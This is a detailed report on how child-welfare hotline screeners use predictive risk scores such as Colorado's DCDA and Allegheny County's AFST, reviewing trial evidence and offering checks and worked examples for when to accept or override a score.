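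The Douglas County teams also applied their doubts unevenly. The DCDA doesn't take the current report into account, which is as good a reason to doubt a 2 as a 19. A 2 for a family that has just moved to Colorado may only reflect missing records, but a team that accepts every score it agrees with will take it as confirmation of its own view. Teams that were really looking for errors would also find some in scores they agreed with.

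The teams may still have been right to keep to their decisions. They had read the report, which the model had not used, so in many cases their view probably deserved more weight. The high scores were also less alarming than they looked, since even a 20 meant only a 35% chance of removal.

That fact makes it hard to learn from experience. If a team dismisses a score of 20, the child most likely won't be removed from home, and the team may conclude that it was right to ignore the score. After ten such cases, the team might remember six or seven apparent false alarms and have heard nothing about the other families, because different caseworkers handled their later referrals.

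Only outcomes for many families can settle the question. Suppose teams want to screen out 200 referrals, and do so despite scores of 19 or 20 on 40 of them. If 2 of those 40 children later come to serious harm, and so do 8 of the other 160, the rate is 5% in both groups, and the teams' own reading of the referrals had already taken account of everything useful in the scores. But if 12 of the 40 come to serious harm, the rate is 30%, and the teams should have heeded the scores.

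The Douglas County transcripts include no such follow-up, so we can't tell from them which of these is closer to the truth. The uneven doubts and the mistaken beliefs about criminal records suggest that at least some of the dismissals were rationalisations. The Allegheny County fault is better evidence that workers can correct an error, because investigators opened cases for more than half of the families whom screeners sent them with underestimated mid-range scores. But those screeners had the missing facts in the county's records, whereas a caseworker who doubts a correctly calculated score often has only the caller's word and a theory about how the model works.

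## Do agencies decide better with the score than without it?

A model can make all the errors described so far and still be worth using if workers make more of them without it. The relevant comparison is therefore how well the same workers decide with and without the score.

Whether the score improves decisions depends on how screeners use it, as well as on how accurate the screeners and the score are separately. Suppose 100 of 1,000 referred children are in danger, and the agency can investigate 300. Screeners working without the score would find 50 of the 100, and investigating the 300 children with the highest scores would find 55. Screeners using the score might find 65 if it helps them catch children they would otherwise have missed, but only 45 if they abandon sound judgements whenever the score disagrees.

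### How well do screeners do without a score?

US agencies investigate about half of the referrals they receive. In the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, teams had no more than 15 minutes on average to discuss each one.

Some of the children screeners turn away do come to harm. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) examined California investigations from 2014 to 2019 and found that most children whose maltreatment investigators confirmed for the first time had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. Some of those reports may have described nothing serious, so not all of the earlier decisions were necessarily mistakes. The figure also leaves out the children screeners turned away who were fine.

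Kentucky's hotline staff use a checklist. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's October 2026 memorandum lists three common critiques of the state's intake process: the screening criteria are narrower than the law, staff don't link repeated reports, and neglect screening doesn't distinguish poverty from neglect. These critiques don't measure how often screening errors occur. A model that counts earlier referrals could help link repeated reports, but it could make the confusion between poverty and neglect worse if benefits records raise a family's score.

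Haim and Vaithianathan also found that staff decisions did not predict which children would be removed within two years, and that screening by score alone would have predicted removals better. But this comparison favours the model, because the staff were not trying to predict removals. A fairer comparison needs an outcome that neither the model nor the agency produces.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

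Grimon and Mills used hospital records for this purpose. Their trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties, which they don't name, and covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate.

The trial tested a model similar to the DCDA and randomly assigned households to two groups. In one group, the team could open the children's scores after hearing the caller's full account. In the other, the screen showed no score. A household stayed in its group if someone reported it again. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. Investigators did not have access to the tool.

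The researchers then counted six kinds of hospital visit that other research has linked to maltreatment. One kind is an avoidable emergency visit, such as one for an asthma attack that proper treatment would have prevented. They included visits to any hospital in the state, starting 30 days after each child entered the trial. A child can have several visits, and one visit can count in more than one row.

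| Kind of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 54.3 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Any injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance use or exposure | 7.9 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Diagnosis of maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

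The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and none of these six results meets that threshold. The 21% fall in injuries amounts to about 3.4 fewer visits per 100 children. The 95% confidence interval for that fall runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%.

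However, all six kinds of visit fell. An index of harm that weighted each kind equally was 0.05 standard deviations lower with the score (p = 0.046). For comparison, the index was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children who entered foster care during the trial than for those who did not.

The index result barely passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers had not specified in advance how they would combine the six measures. They added the detailed plan for the hospital outcomes to the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economists' trials, in September 2022, about six months after the trial ended. They wrote that they had only just received the codebooks for the records. A simpler measure, the number of separate hospital visits, fell by 13%, with a p-value of 0.10.

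Other checks support the finding. For 11% of the children assigned to the score group, the team tried to open the score but found it temporarily unavailable. Those children fared about the same as children in the group without scores, as one would expect if the score itself made the difference. The researchers also found no significant change in low-priority hospital visits, so families probably had not just stopped seeking care.

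Rhema Vaithianathan and her colleagues, not Grimon and Mills, built the model, and their research centre supplied the scores and the record of each household's group. The trial is part of a research programme that Vaithianathan leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein. The hospital records came from a state association that had no part in the tool, so they are more independent evidence than a count of the agency's own removals.

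The trial is the best evidence so far that a hotline score can make children safer. Its results may not apply to every agency, partly because this county investigated only about 30% of referrals and always made decisions in teams.

### How a score can help workers who don't follow it

Teams investigated about the same number of families as before, and the investigation rate hardly varied with the score, whether or not teams could see it. The result therefore did not come from teams investigating more children with high scores.

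The score changed which families the teams chose at each level of risk. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children sent by teams with the score, compared with 6% of those sent by teams without it. Among children whose referrals the teams closed, later harm on the hospital index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had the score (significant only at the 10% level). The teams with the score seem to have been better at recognising which families did not need a visit.

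Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped by summarising the family's history. Normally, a team member has to search through old records while the others discuss the call. With the history reduced to a number, the team could pay more attention to what was happening now.

Suppose two children both have a score of 18. The agency finished investigating the first child's family last month, and the new call repeats the same complaint. In the second family, the mother's new partner moved in last week, and a teacher has seen a bruise. Another visit to the first family may achieve little, while a visit to the second could prevent an injury. The team can't tell these cases apart by the score, but they can see from it that both children have a worrying history, which is a reason to ask what has changed. In the trial, 30% of the children with the highest score had already been the subject of an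 investigation in the previous year.

The teams' discussion notes offer some support. With the score, teams were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Almost all of the reduction in harm came from difficult referrals, such as those whose notes contained a question mark or the word "unclear". About half of all referrals had at least one such sign of uncertainty.

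This account is plausible but less certain than the trial's main result. The notes varied in detail, and the researchers chose which words to group together. It is also possible that any number on the screen would have reminded teams to think about the family's history. If so, a short written summary of past referrals might work as well as a predictive model, but the trial did not test such a summary.

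### The Douglas County trial

The DCDA also went through a year-long randomized trial that began in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman carried out the evaluation, which the developers describe as independent in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019).

The effects were modest. Grimon and Mills, citing a 2022 version of the study, report slightly shorter team discussions and some change in investigation rates. The trial was too small to detect effects on what later happened to the children, partly because the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted it. The modest effects are consistent with the recordings of Douglas County meetings, in which high scores rarely changed the teams' decisions.

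The two trials tested similar tools in the same state but assigned access to the score differently. The larger county assigned each household once. Douglas County assigned teams by the day, so a family reported twice might get a team with the score the first time and a team without it the second.

This makes later outcomes hard to compare. Suppose half of the teams can see the score and the agency receives four reports about a family. The chance that at least one team sees the family's score is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, which leaves no clean comparison group for counting later injuries. The method works better for decisions that teams make the same day, such as whether to investigate.

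The Douglas County results don't contradict the fall in harm that Grimon and Mills found, because a trial can have too little data to detect a benefit that exists. Grimon and Mills also found little change in how many families teams investigated, so they would have missed the possible benefit if they had measured only that.

### Morning and afternoon meetings in a western county

Haim and Vaithianathan studied a large county that introduced a hotline model in December 2021. They had about 130,000 observations from October 2020 to September 2023, each pairing one child with one referral. Because of a technical limit in the county's case system, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones.

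This gave the researchers something like an accidental experiment. If morning and afternoon teams otherwise handle similar referrals alike, a difference between their decisions should come from the score. The researchers report that access to the score led teams to screen in fewer low-risk referrals and to send more of the families they screened in to an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation. They found no effect on higher-risk referrals.

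In the fullest analysis, the screen-in rate for referrals in the model's low and medium categories was about 9 percentage points lower with the tool than without it. The rate for the very low category barely changed.

The evidence for these effects is weaker than the large dataset suggests. The main analysis of screening decisions used only 6,845 observations. Before adjustments, the screen-in rate in that group was 6 percentage points lower when teams used the tool. In a wider group of 12,243 observations from after the launch, the rate was 7 points higher with the tool (46% against 39%). The result needs confirmation because its direction depends on which referrals the researchers include.

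The morning and afternoon referrals also differed. In the afternoon, 30% of referrals had very low scores, compared with 27% in the morning, and the types of allegation were different too. Researchers could normally allow for this by checking how much the two sessions differed before the tool was in use. The abstract describes this design, called difference-in-differences, but according to the paper's limitations section, unreliable timestamps made it impossible. Morning teams may therefore have made different decisions even without the score. Teams could also choose whether to open the score, so they may have used it more for certain kinds of referral.

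Vaithianathan develops models of this kind, so she had a professional interest in the result. But the paper openly reports that the effects were small and faded after the first months.

Haim and Vaithianathan offer several explanations for why the effect faded. Workers may have started to ignore the score, although records show that they opened it more often over time. The model may have become less accurate as conditions changed after the pandemic. Or workers may have learned from the score. The same pool of staff served in both sessions, so workers who learned from it in the morning could have applied the lesson in the afternoon. The gap between the sessions would then shrink even if decisions in both had improved.

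The researchers also tested whether the colour shown with each score, from green to red, affected decisions. Two referrals with nearly the same predicted risk could appear in different colours if they fell on opposite sides of a boundary. Teams were more likely to screen in a referral just above the boundary between orange and red than one just below it. Most of the other boundaries had no effect. Some teams seem to have treated red as a recommendation, although the county had not told them to.

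### The 2019 evaluation of the AFST

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, conducted the first major evaluation of a hotline model's effect on decisions. They compared about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. The evaluation is now mainly of historical interest because it covers the original AFST, which Allegheny County has since replaced.

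The evaluators worked at Stanford University, which had won the contract from the county. A public-private partnership funded both the tool and its evaluation, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017).

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince looked for changes in level or trend after the launch. They counted a screen-in as accurate if the agency took further action after investigating, or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. They counted a screen-out as accurate if nobody reported the child again in that time. The results were mixed:

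- **Accuracy of screen-ins:** This rose after the launch, but part of the gain faded.
- **Accuracy of screen-outs:** This may have fallen slightly, mostly for children aged 4 to 6.
- **Workload:** The share of children screened in had been falling, and the decline stopped.
- **Consistency:** The 11 screeners who handled many referrals in both periods did not become significantly more alike in their results.

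The gain in screen-in accuracy is the most encouraging of these findings, because investigators decided on further action without seeing the score. But further action is itself an agency decision, and a new report is an uncertain sign of harm. The decline in investigations also ended, which could mean that screeners were catching more children in danger or that they were troubling more families unnecessarily.

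The county also changed other rules at about the same time. Before the launch, staff had to visit any home with a child under 7 before they could decide not to investigate. The county lowered that age limit to 4. This could explain the small loss of accuracy among children aged 4 to 6, whom staff no longer had to visit. The evaluation therefore measures the combined effect of the tool and the new rules.

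Effects faded in both Allegheny County and the western county, which suggests that an agency can't assume an early improvement will last. In the Colorado trial, the reduction in harm was similar for children who entered in each of the first three quarters of the sample, but there was no reduction for those in the last quarter. The researchers had little time to follow that last group, so this may not be a true decline.

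### Should agencies make workers follow the score more closely?

Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could make investigation the default for high and very high scores and require a written reason for any override. Allegheny County already has such a default. They argue that the model predicts removals better than staff do, and that workers may stop using the tool if no rule governs its use.

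Grimon and Mills estimated instead that teams using the score at their own discretion probably reduced harm more and treated groups more fairly than they would have if the score alone had decided who got an investigation, or if a mandatory threshold had applied. Nobody tested these alternatives on real families, partly because the law would not have allowed the score to decide alone, so the comparison depends on the researchers' assumptions. Still, hospital visits are a better measure of safety than the removals the model was built to predict, and the evidence for stricter rules is weaker.

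A new trial in Pennsylvania shows that workers sometimes do act on high scores. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors received the score during investigations rather than at the hotline. Access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment.

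Reports may have fallen because children were safer, but callers also have less reason to report parents whose children are living in foster care. The fall in reports therefore doesn't show whether every extra placement was necessary.

Results across many agencies are less striking. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) used data from more than one million maltreatment investigations. According to Haim and Vaithianathan's summary, the study covered 121 counties and found no clear reduction in later maltreatment assessments. As in the Northampton trial, staff saw the scores during investigations, so the results can't establish how well hotline scores work.

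### Why a good average can't justify one override

The Colorado trial gives fairly good evidence that teams made better decisions on average with the score, but it does not show which decisions improved. Suppose access to a score changes 50 decisions, 30 for the better and 20 for the worse. A trial would show a net gain of 10, the same as if the score had changed only 10 decisions, all for the better.

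The trials also randomized only access to the score. Teams chose when to override it, presumably because something about the referral seemed to justify doing so. If children did well after overrides, the teams may have judged correctly, or they may have overridden the score mainly in cases that were safer to begin with. When a team closes a referral despite a score of 19, nobody can observe what would have happened to the child if an investigator had visited.

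An agency could learn more by investigating a random sample of the high-scoring referrals that its teams wanted to close. If investigators found serious danger in many of those homes, the teams were overriding the score too often. The share of homes with serious danger wouldn't show whether any particular override was reasonable, which depends on whether the facts the team had that day gave it a reason to doubt the score.

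## What should a caseworker check before accepting or overriding a score?

A caseworker has good grounds to override a score when the data behind it left out a fact about the family, or included one that was wrong or out of date. Caseworkers can look for these problems by asking eight questions. Nobody has tested the questions as a set, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

A caseworker should first check whether the caller describes a child in danger now. If so, the worker arranges a response before looking at the score. In Douglas County this happens anyway, because the DCDA can't produce a score until the day after the call. The Centre for Social Data Analytics attributes the delay to the state system, which matches people to their records overnight.

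In the table, "outcome data" means data on what happened after real screening decisions support the check. "Seen in practice" means researchers watched workers do something similar but did not measure whether it helped. "Reasoned" means the check follows from how the models work.

| | Question | What settles it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What event does the score predict, and over what period? | The tool's methodology report or training guide | Reasoned |
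| 2 | Are the right people on the referral, in the right roles? | The caller, dates of birth, custody and jail records | Seen in practice |
| 3 | Do the model's inputs agree with the case file? | Past referrals and placements in the case system | Outcome data, mainly for scores that are too low |
| 4 | Is the history absent, or only unrecorded here? | "Where did the family live before?" and a request to that agency | Reasoned |
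| 5 | How old are the entries that matter? | The dates in the file | Seen in practice |
| 6 | What does the caller report that the model can't read? | "What did you see yourself, and when?" | Seen in practice |
| 7 | Which child produced the score? | Each child's own score or, failing that, each child's history | Reasoned |
| 8 | What protective facts are known? | A named person who can confirm them | Reasoned |

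Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) gives the usual time to process a referral as 30 to 60 minutes, which is enough time for all eight checks. A team with only about 15 minutes, like those in the western county, should probably start with the people, the unrecorded history and the caller's account, because the software can't check those by itself.

### The event and the people

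A score ranks a child's chance of a particular outcome within a set period, and the caseworker should know both the outcome and the period. The outcome differs between tools. FREOPP lists future maltreatment, repeat reports and entry to foster care as typical targets. Oregon DHS built a screening tool that estimated the chance of a removal, a future investigation, or both. Workers can misread even a familiar form. *C2.12 Structured Decision Making Safety and Risk Assessments*, part of Kentucky CHFS's practice manual, cautions that the SDM risk level does not predict recurrence and shows only whether a family is more or less likely to have future contact with child protective services.

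A model may treat the same record differently depending on the person's role in the case. The DCDA has separate predictors for the child being scored, the other children, the parents, other adults and alleged perpetrators. If a screener mistakenly lists a visiting uncle as a parent, his history goes into the predictors for parents.

The software also has to find each person's records. When the DCDA's builders examined its matching, the system linked a person to past records only if the first name, last name, Social Security number and date of birth all agreed. The county later added matching rules that the builders had recommended. But if a caller knows a boyfriend only as "Mike" and can't give his date of birth, the score may leave out his history. Allegheny County uses a less strict method, which estimates how likely two records are to belong to the same person. Some people there still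 have two ID numbers, and a score can omit everything held under the second one.

A worker who finds such a mistake should correct the referral and run the tool again, keeping both scores and the reason for the change. Los Angeles County DCFS's *Clarification on Deleting SDM Assessments* (2025) sets a similar rule for SDM forms: staff who learn something new must complete another assessment and explain why, and may not delete the approved one. Workers should not rerun the tool with a family member left out just to see a different score.

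### Wrong, missing and old records

Of the eight checks, comparing the score with the file has the best support. During the software fault, Allegheny County's screeners had the correct records and made up for many of the scores that were too low. A worker who can't see the model's inputs can still make a rough comparison. If a family with five referrals and a past placement gets a score of 4, the worker should recheck the names and dates of birth.

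In a survey for the county's process evaluation, more than 60% of screeners said they rarely or never searched further when a score was high. Some had already searched before running the tool, which works just as well. Others saw no point because the score was based on the same data, but a worker could find errors in those data by rereading them. Nearly three quarters of the screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. The software fault was active at the time, so some of them were probably right.

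An empty file doesn't prove that a family has no child welfare history. Another agency may hold the records, and the law requires some to be deleted. In Pennsylvania, an unfounded report stays in the system for one year and 120 days, after which the AFST can no longer count it. The worker should write "unknown" rather than "none" until someone has asked the other agency and received an answer.

The AFST sometimes gives no score because the county has only demographic details on everyone involved, as happened with about 10% of referrals in April 2017. A missing score is different from a low score. Between December 2016 and November 2018, investigators accepted for services 29% of the unscored referrals they investigated.

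Whether old entries are a reason to discount a score depends on the model. The DCDA counts referrals separately for the past 3, 6, 12 and 24 months and for earlier periods, so it can already give old ones less weight. A worker who marks the score down because the referrals are old may be repeating that adjustment. The "ever in" predictors that the ACLU found in the AFST don't separate old events from recent ones, so a jail stay from 2009 is a better reason to doubt an AFST score. Allegheny County Department of Human Services published a list of the weighted variables in the AFST's second version, and every agency should give its staff a similar, up-to-date list.

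### The call, the siblings and the protective facts

The DCDA uses 26 predictors from the current referral, but they record who is involved, such as the number of alleged victims, not what happened. With either the DCDA or the AFST, the worker has to find out what the caller saw, when it happened, who is with the child tonight and what has changed in the past few weeks.

If a referral is given the highest score of any child on it, a call about a toddler may carry the score of a teenage brother. That score can still reflect a real risk to the teenager. Allegheny County found that staff often overrode the high-risk label for older children when the allegations did not feel like abuse or neglect. These children had long histories with the agency, and hospital data showed that they faced a higher risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury. Even if the toddler is safe, the worker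 should ask whether the teenager needs a different kind of help.

Protective facts need the most care, because a hopeful worker can find one in almost any family. "Grandmother is supportive" is too vague to use, whereas "Grandmother has slept at the house every night since 2 October, and the school confirms that she collects the child" is specific, current and checkable. Taking part in services is a weaker reason to lower an estimate, since a model may already account for it. According to the county, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower AFST score for 45% of families.

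### What the score has already counted

Suppose an agency's records cover 1,000 children, 100 of whom entered foster care. Thirty of those 100 had five or more earlier referrals, and so did 90 of the other 900. A child with that many referrals therefore has a 25% risk of removal (30 out of 120), compared with 10% for all the children. The odds of removal are 1 to 3 for a child with that many referrals, three times the overall odds of 1 to 9.

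A model that uses referral counts has already tripled the odds for a child with five referrals. If a worker sees the high score, notices the five referrals in the file and triples the odds again, the worker's estimate rises from 25% to 50%, although nobody has learned anything new about the child.

A high number of past referrals is a weak reason to go above the score, because the model already takes referral history into account. The DCDA has 93 predictors on referral history alone, including counts for each of seven reasons for referral. The notes on those referrals are more useful to check, because they may show something a count leaves out, such as that each injury was worse than the last or that one angry neighbour made all the calls.

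Double counting also happens with low scores. A worker who treats a score of 2 and the family's lack of history with the agency as separate evidence of low risk is counting the same evidence twice.

### Warning signs in each direction

A high score may be too high if:

- an adult on the referral has died, is in prison or no longer has any contact with the child;
- the file contains places or dates that can't belong to this person, which suggests that the software has merged two people;
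- most of the earlier referrals came from one party to a dispute, and investigators found nothing;
- the worrying entries are many years old, and the model counts them whatever their age;
- the child with the highest score no longer lives in the home.

A low score may be too low if:

- the family has recently moved from another county or state;
- somebody on the referral has no date of birth or has changed names;
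- a new adult has moved in, or the caller mentions one who is not on the referral;
- the parents use private doctors and clinics;
- few people outside the home see the child, so few people could have made a report.

Allegheny County's screeners were worse at catching scores that were too high, so the first list may need more deliberate effort. Each sign is a reason to look further, but only a confirmed fact justifies overriding the score. High scores are still informative, since Grimon and Mills found in the Colorado trial that children with higher scores had more harm in their hospital records, even among those whose scores the teams never saw. The tool's developers had no access to those records.

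### Why a low score can't cancel a report of present danger

A low score describes what usually happened to children with similar records. A credible report that a child is in danger tonight is evidence about that particular child, and the score can't reflect it if the model's inputs don't include the report. The caseworker can send someone to check on the child without first showing that the score is wrong.

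The DCDA's builders looked at children in the Denver area who died or nearly died more than 60 days after a scored referral. About 45% had never scored in the top quarter of risk, and 3.7% had never scored above the bottom quarter. These children all had an earlier referral to score, and a child whom nobody has reported before is even harder for a model to identify. High scores also seemed less strongly linked to these incidents for Black children, although the numbers were too small to be sure. The builders advised telling screeners about this apparent difference.

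In Allegheny County, investigators accepted for services 35% of the low-scoring referrals they looked into, compared with 45% of those with the mandatory label. Screeners had presumably picked out the most worrying of the low-scoring referrals, and the software fault had made some of those scores too low. Even so, a rule of closing every low-scoring referral would have missed the families in that 35%.

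Structured Decision Making (SDM) tools let some facts outweigh the risk score. North Carolina's Department of Health and Human Services (NCDHHS) uses a form that sets the risk level to high, whatever the points total, if an infant has a non-accidental injury or a sexual abuser is likely to have access to the victim. The South Australian manual by NCCD (2021), the non-profit behind SDM, has a similar list that covers non-accidental injuries to children under three. In California's version, workers judge immediate safety separately from long-term risk, and they open a case for an unsafe child even when the risk level is low.

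It helps to judge risk separately from the severity of the safety threat. In a 2018 study that Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises, screeners rated each referral from 1 to 3 on both, and the two ratings were multiplied. A child with an untroubled history who is in grave danger today (1 × 3) therefore gets the same score as a child with an alarming history and no present threat (3 × 1), though only the first needs a visit tonight.

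### A misleadingly high score

Both of the following referrals are invented, and both go to a hotline with Allegheny County's current defaults.

A school secretary reports that Mia, aged 6, has been picked up 40 minutes late twice this month. The score is 19, so the software sets the decision to "screen in". The referral lists Mia, her mother, her father and her 15-year-old brother.

The screener knows that the tool predicts removal within two years, and next checks the people listed on the referral. Court records show that the father has lived in another state since 2022 and has no contact with Mia, and that the brother has lived with his grandmother since 2024. The screener takes both off the referral and runs the tool again. The score is now 18, which is still high enough for the default.

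The number of referrals in the file is correct, and the family has always lived in the county, so missing history is unlikely. But all six referrals date from 2017 to 2020, and the mother's only jail stay was in 2017. The model's "ever in jail" predictor does not take that date into account. Mia is now the only child on the referral, so the score of 18 is hers.

The screener then asks the secretary what she saw. Mia waited indoors with staff both times. She was clean, had eaten and was happy to leave with her mother, whose new shift ends after school closes. Staff have noticed no injuries and no other change. An aunt has agreed to collect Mia from Monday, and the school has the aunt's written confirmation.

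The screener recommends a screen-out with an offer of after-school care, and the supervisor approves this note:

> I am overriding the score of 18 and screening this referral out because court records show that the father and brother live elsewhere (the score is 19 with them listed), and the file has no concern about this home since 2020. The school secretary reports that Mia was picked up late twice but was supervised, unhurt and happy to go home. The secretary also has written confirmation that an aunt will collect Mia from Monday.

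The screener can't see how the model weighted the old records, so the note leaves that out. The decision could still turn out badly. Mia's family has a worrying history, and another call about her would deserve a fresh look.

### A misleadingly low score

A school nurse reports that Leo, aged 8, has diabetes and has come to school without insulin for the third time in two weeks. Today he is confused and vomiting. The nurse has called an ambulance but can't reach his mother. Her new partner answered the phone, slurring his words, and said he would "sort it out later". The score is 3 and Leo is the only child, so the software sets the decision to "screen out".

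The screener asks for an immediate response before doing anything else, because the nurse's account is first-hand and Leo's condition is dangerous now. The remaining checks are still worth doing, since the investigator may learn from them what to expect at the house.

The referral gives only the partner's first name. The school's pickup form has his full name and date of birth, and a search finds two earlier referrals about his own children. With those records attached, the score rises to 9, which is still in the low range and does not change the decision.

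The file on Leo and his mother starts in August, when they arrived from another state. The screener requests that state's records and writes "history unknown". The nurse says that the mother used to bring the insulin herself every morning, which is a protective fact, but it stopped being true two weeks ago. The supervisor approves this note:

> We are overriding the low-risk default and screening this report in for immediate response because the school nurse reports that Leo, 8, is confused and vomiting after arriving without insulin for the third time in two weeks, and his mother can't be reached. The score is 3, or 9 with the partner's records added, but it covers only the two months since the family moved here from another state. We have asked that state for its files.

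### Recording an override

Both notes give the score, the decision, the facts that led to it and the source of each fact, so a supervisor can check those facts with a phone call or a search.

A note should also make clear whether the worker thinks the score is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a worker can trust a score and still decide against it, because the call, the available staff and any recent investigation also matter. If the score is wrong, somebody needs to correct the records or report a fault. Allegheny County added a way for staff to flag scores that seem wrong in the AFST.

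Agencies' rules on overrides differ mainly in which direction they allow:

| Tool | Permitted change | What the worker must provide |
|---|---|---|
| AFST, second version | Either default, in either direction | Written justification for overriding the high-risk default |
| North Carolina SDM form | One level up or down | A reason and a supervisor's approval |
| South Australia SDM form | One level up only | A reason and a supervisor's approval |
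| Ohio's override to "intensive" | Up to the "intensive" level | At least one ticked reason and a written explanation |

The Ohio rule comes from Ohio SACWIS, the state's child welfare case system, which allows 2,000 characters for the explanation. The SDM rules don't fully transfer to predictive models, because an SDM worker has filled in every item and knows what produced the total. An upward-only rule would also prevent a hotline worker from correcting Mia's score.

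The federal Child Welfare Information Gateway's *AI in Child Welfare* (2026) gives more general guidance, recommending human review of outputs, a log, and a procedure for staff to challenge or correct errors. This advice is about tools for managing the workforce, but it applies equally well to risk scores.

Douglas County planned a second review of referrals where the team disagreed with the tool, either because it wanted to screen out a high score or because it had screened in a low one. Under this plan, a referral would get no extra review if it had a low score and the team mistakenly wanted to screen it out, although a separate county rule requires a second supervisor to review any screen-out of a child under six. For older children, the team itself has to check whether history is missing and what the caller saw, even when the score supports its decision.

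## Can training teach workers to find the errors, and what must the agency add?

A worker can read the eight checks in a few minutes, but learning to recognise a doubtful score takes practice on cases with known answers, and hotline work provides few of those.

### Why experience teaches slowly

A screener who closes a referral may wait months to learn how it turned out, and often never does. If nobody reports the family again, the child may have been safe, or the abuse may have gone on unnoticed. If somebody does, a different screener may take the call. To see a pattern in these outcomes, someone has to search the agency's records, as Grimon and Mills did with California's investigations.

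Each screener also sees too few mistakes to learn much from them. At the rates that Rittenhouse and colleagues found in Allegheny County after the AFST's launch, a screener who handles 300 referrals a year would screen out about four to eight in which a child enters foster care within six months. Those cases would differ in score, allegation and family history, and in some, nothing in the call or file would have pointed to danger.

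Investigations produce more information, but that information is easy to misread. A removal doesn't prove that a score of 19 was right, because the judge may have acted on something that happened a year after the call. A child staying at home doesn't prove the score wrong either, since services may have made the home safer.

### The trouble with marking answers right or wrong

Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) report in *Training Towards Critical Use* that most research on training people to use predictive tools compares each decision with a correct answer. They point out that this works only if the answer matches both what the model predicts and what the worker is trying to achieve. At a hotline, the recorded answer is usually whether the child was removed from home, which matches what the model predicts but not what the worker is trying to achieve.

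Suppose a trainer uses old referrals and marks a screen-in as correct if a judge later removed the child. A trainee reads that a child has no winter coat, finds nothing else of concern and screens the referral out. In the real case, police arrested the mother 14 months later for something unrelated, and a judge removed the child. The trainee loses a mark for a sound decision and may learn to screen in referrals that report only a missing coat.

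Asking trainees to predict removal itself would be no better. Even among children with the DCDA's top score, about 65 in 100 stay at home, so a trainee would earn the most marks by answering "no removal" every time.

Members of the same team raised a related objection in an earlier design paper, *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2022). They argue that measuring workers against the model's target assumes workers should learn to act as the model would. Workers who learned to do that perfectly would make the model's mistakes too and could no longer catch them.

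### The critical-use experiment

The 2023 paper proposes a different aim for training, "critical use", which means weighing a prediction against the worker's own information that the model lacks. Critical use is judged by the worker's reasoning, not by the outcome. A screener who discounts a score of 19 because the father is in prison has used the score critically, even if the child later enters care for another reason.

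In a randomized online experiment on child maltreatment screening, Kawakami and colleagues gave novices fast, low-stakes practice at making screening decisions with a model's help. The novices came to disagree with the model in patterns that resembled those of experienced workers. When they explained their decisions, they drew on the written story of each case, which the model could not use, to judge when to rely on its prediction.

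This is the most relevant training result for hotline staff because it concerns the same kind of decision they make. It suggests that people don't need years on a hotline to learn to look for what a model has missed.

But a trainee can resemble an experienced worker and still be wrong. Suppose experienced workers disagree with the score on 30 of 100 practice cases and are right on 20 of those 30. A trainee who copies them exactly makes the same 10 mistakes. A better trainee, who disagrees with the score only on the 20 cases where they were right, matches them on 90 cases and so looks less expert than the trainee who copied them.

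Experienced workers do have such blind spots. In Allegheny County, more than half of the false mandatory labels led to an investigation, and in the Douglas County recordings, no team questioned a score that matched its own view. A novice could come to resemble these workers by picking up the same habits.

Online novices also work under easier conditions than agency staff, with no caller on the line, no queue of referrals and no manager watching how often they override the score. The experiment can't show whether a screener would keep up the habit under those pressures, or whether doing so would make children safer.

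### Learning from a model in other fields

A larger body of evidence comes from medicine. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered field experiments at a teaching hospital in China, where 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. One experiment randomly assigned the novices to have a predictive model's help during training, during the diagnostic work that followed, at both stages or at neither.

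Novices who had trained with the model made more accurate diagnoses afterwards, even without its help, though the gain was larger when they still had it. But training with the model was associated with more shared mistakes than using it during diagnosis was.

Shared mistakes reduce what an agency gains from deciding in teams. Suppose three workers each miss 20% of the children in danger and the majority decides. If their mistakes are unrelated, the team misses about 10%, because at least two workers have to be wrong about the same child. If all three learned from the same model and miss the same children, the team misses 20%, the same as one worker alone.

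In the other experiment, novices who had the model's help during earlier diagnostic work did better in later work without it and made fewer shared mistakes. The benefit therefore depends partly on when people get the help. He and colleagues also review studies in which people learned less from a tool that gave them complete answers, especially if it did so before they had tried to understand the problem themselves.

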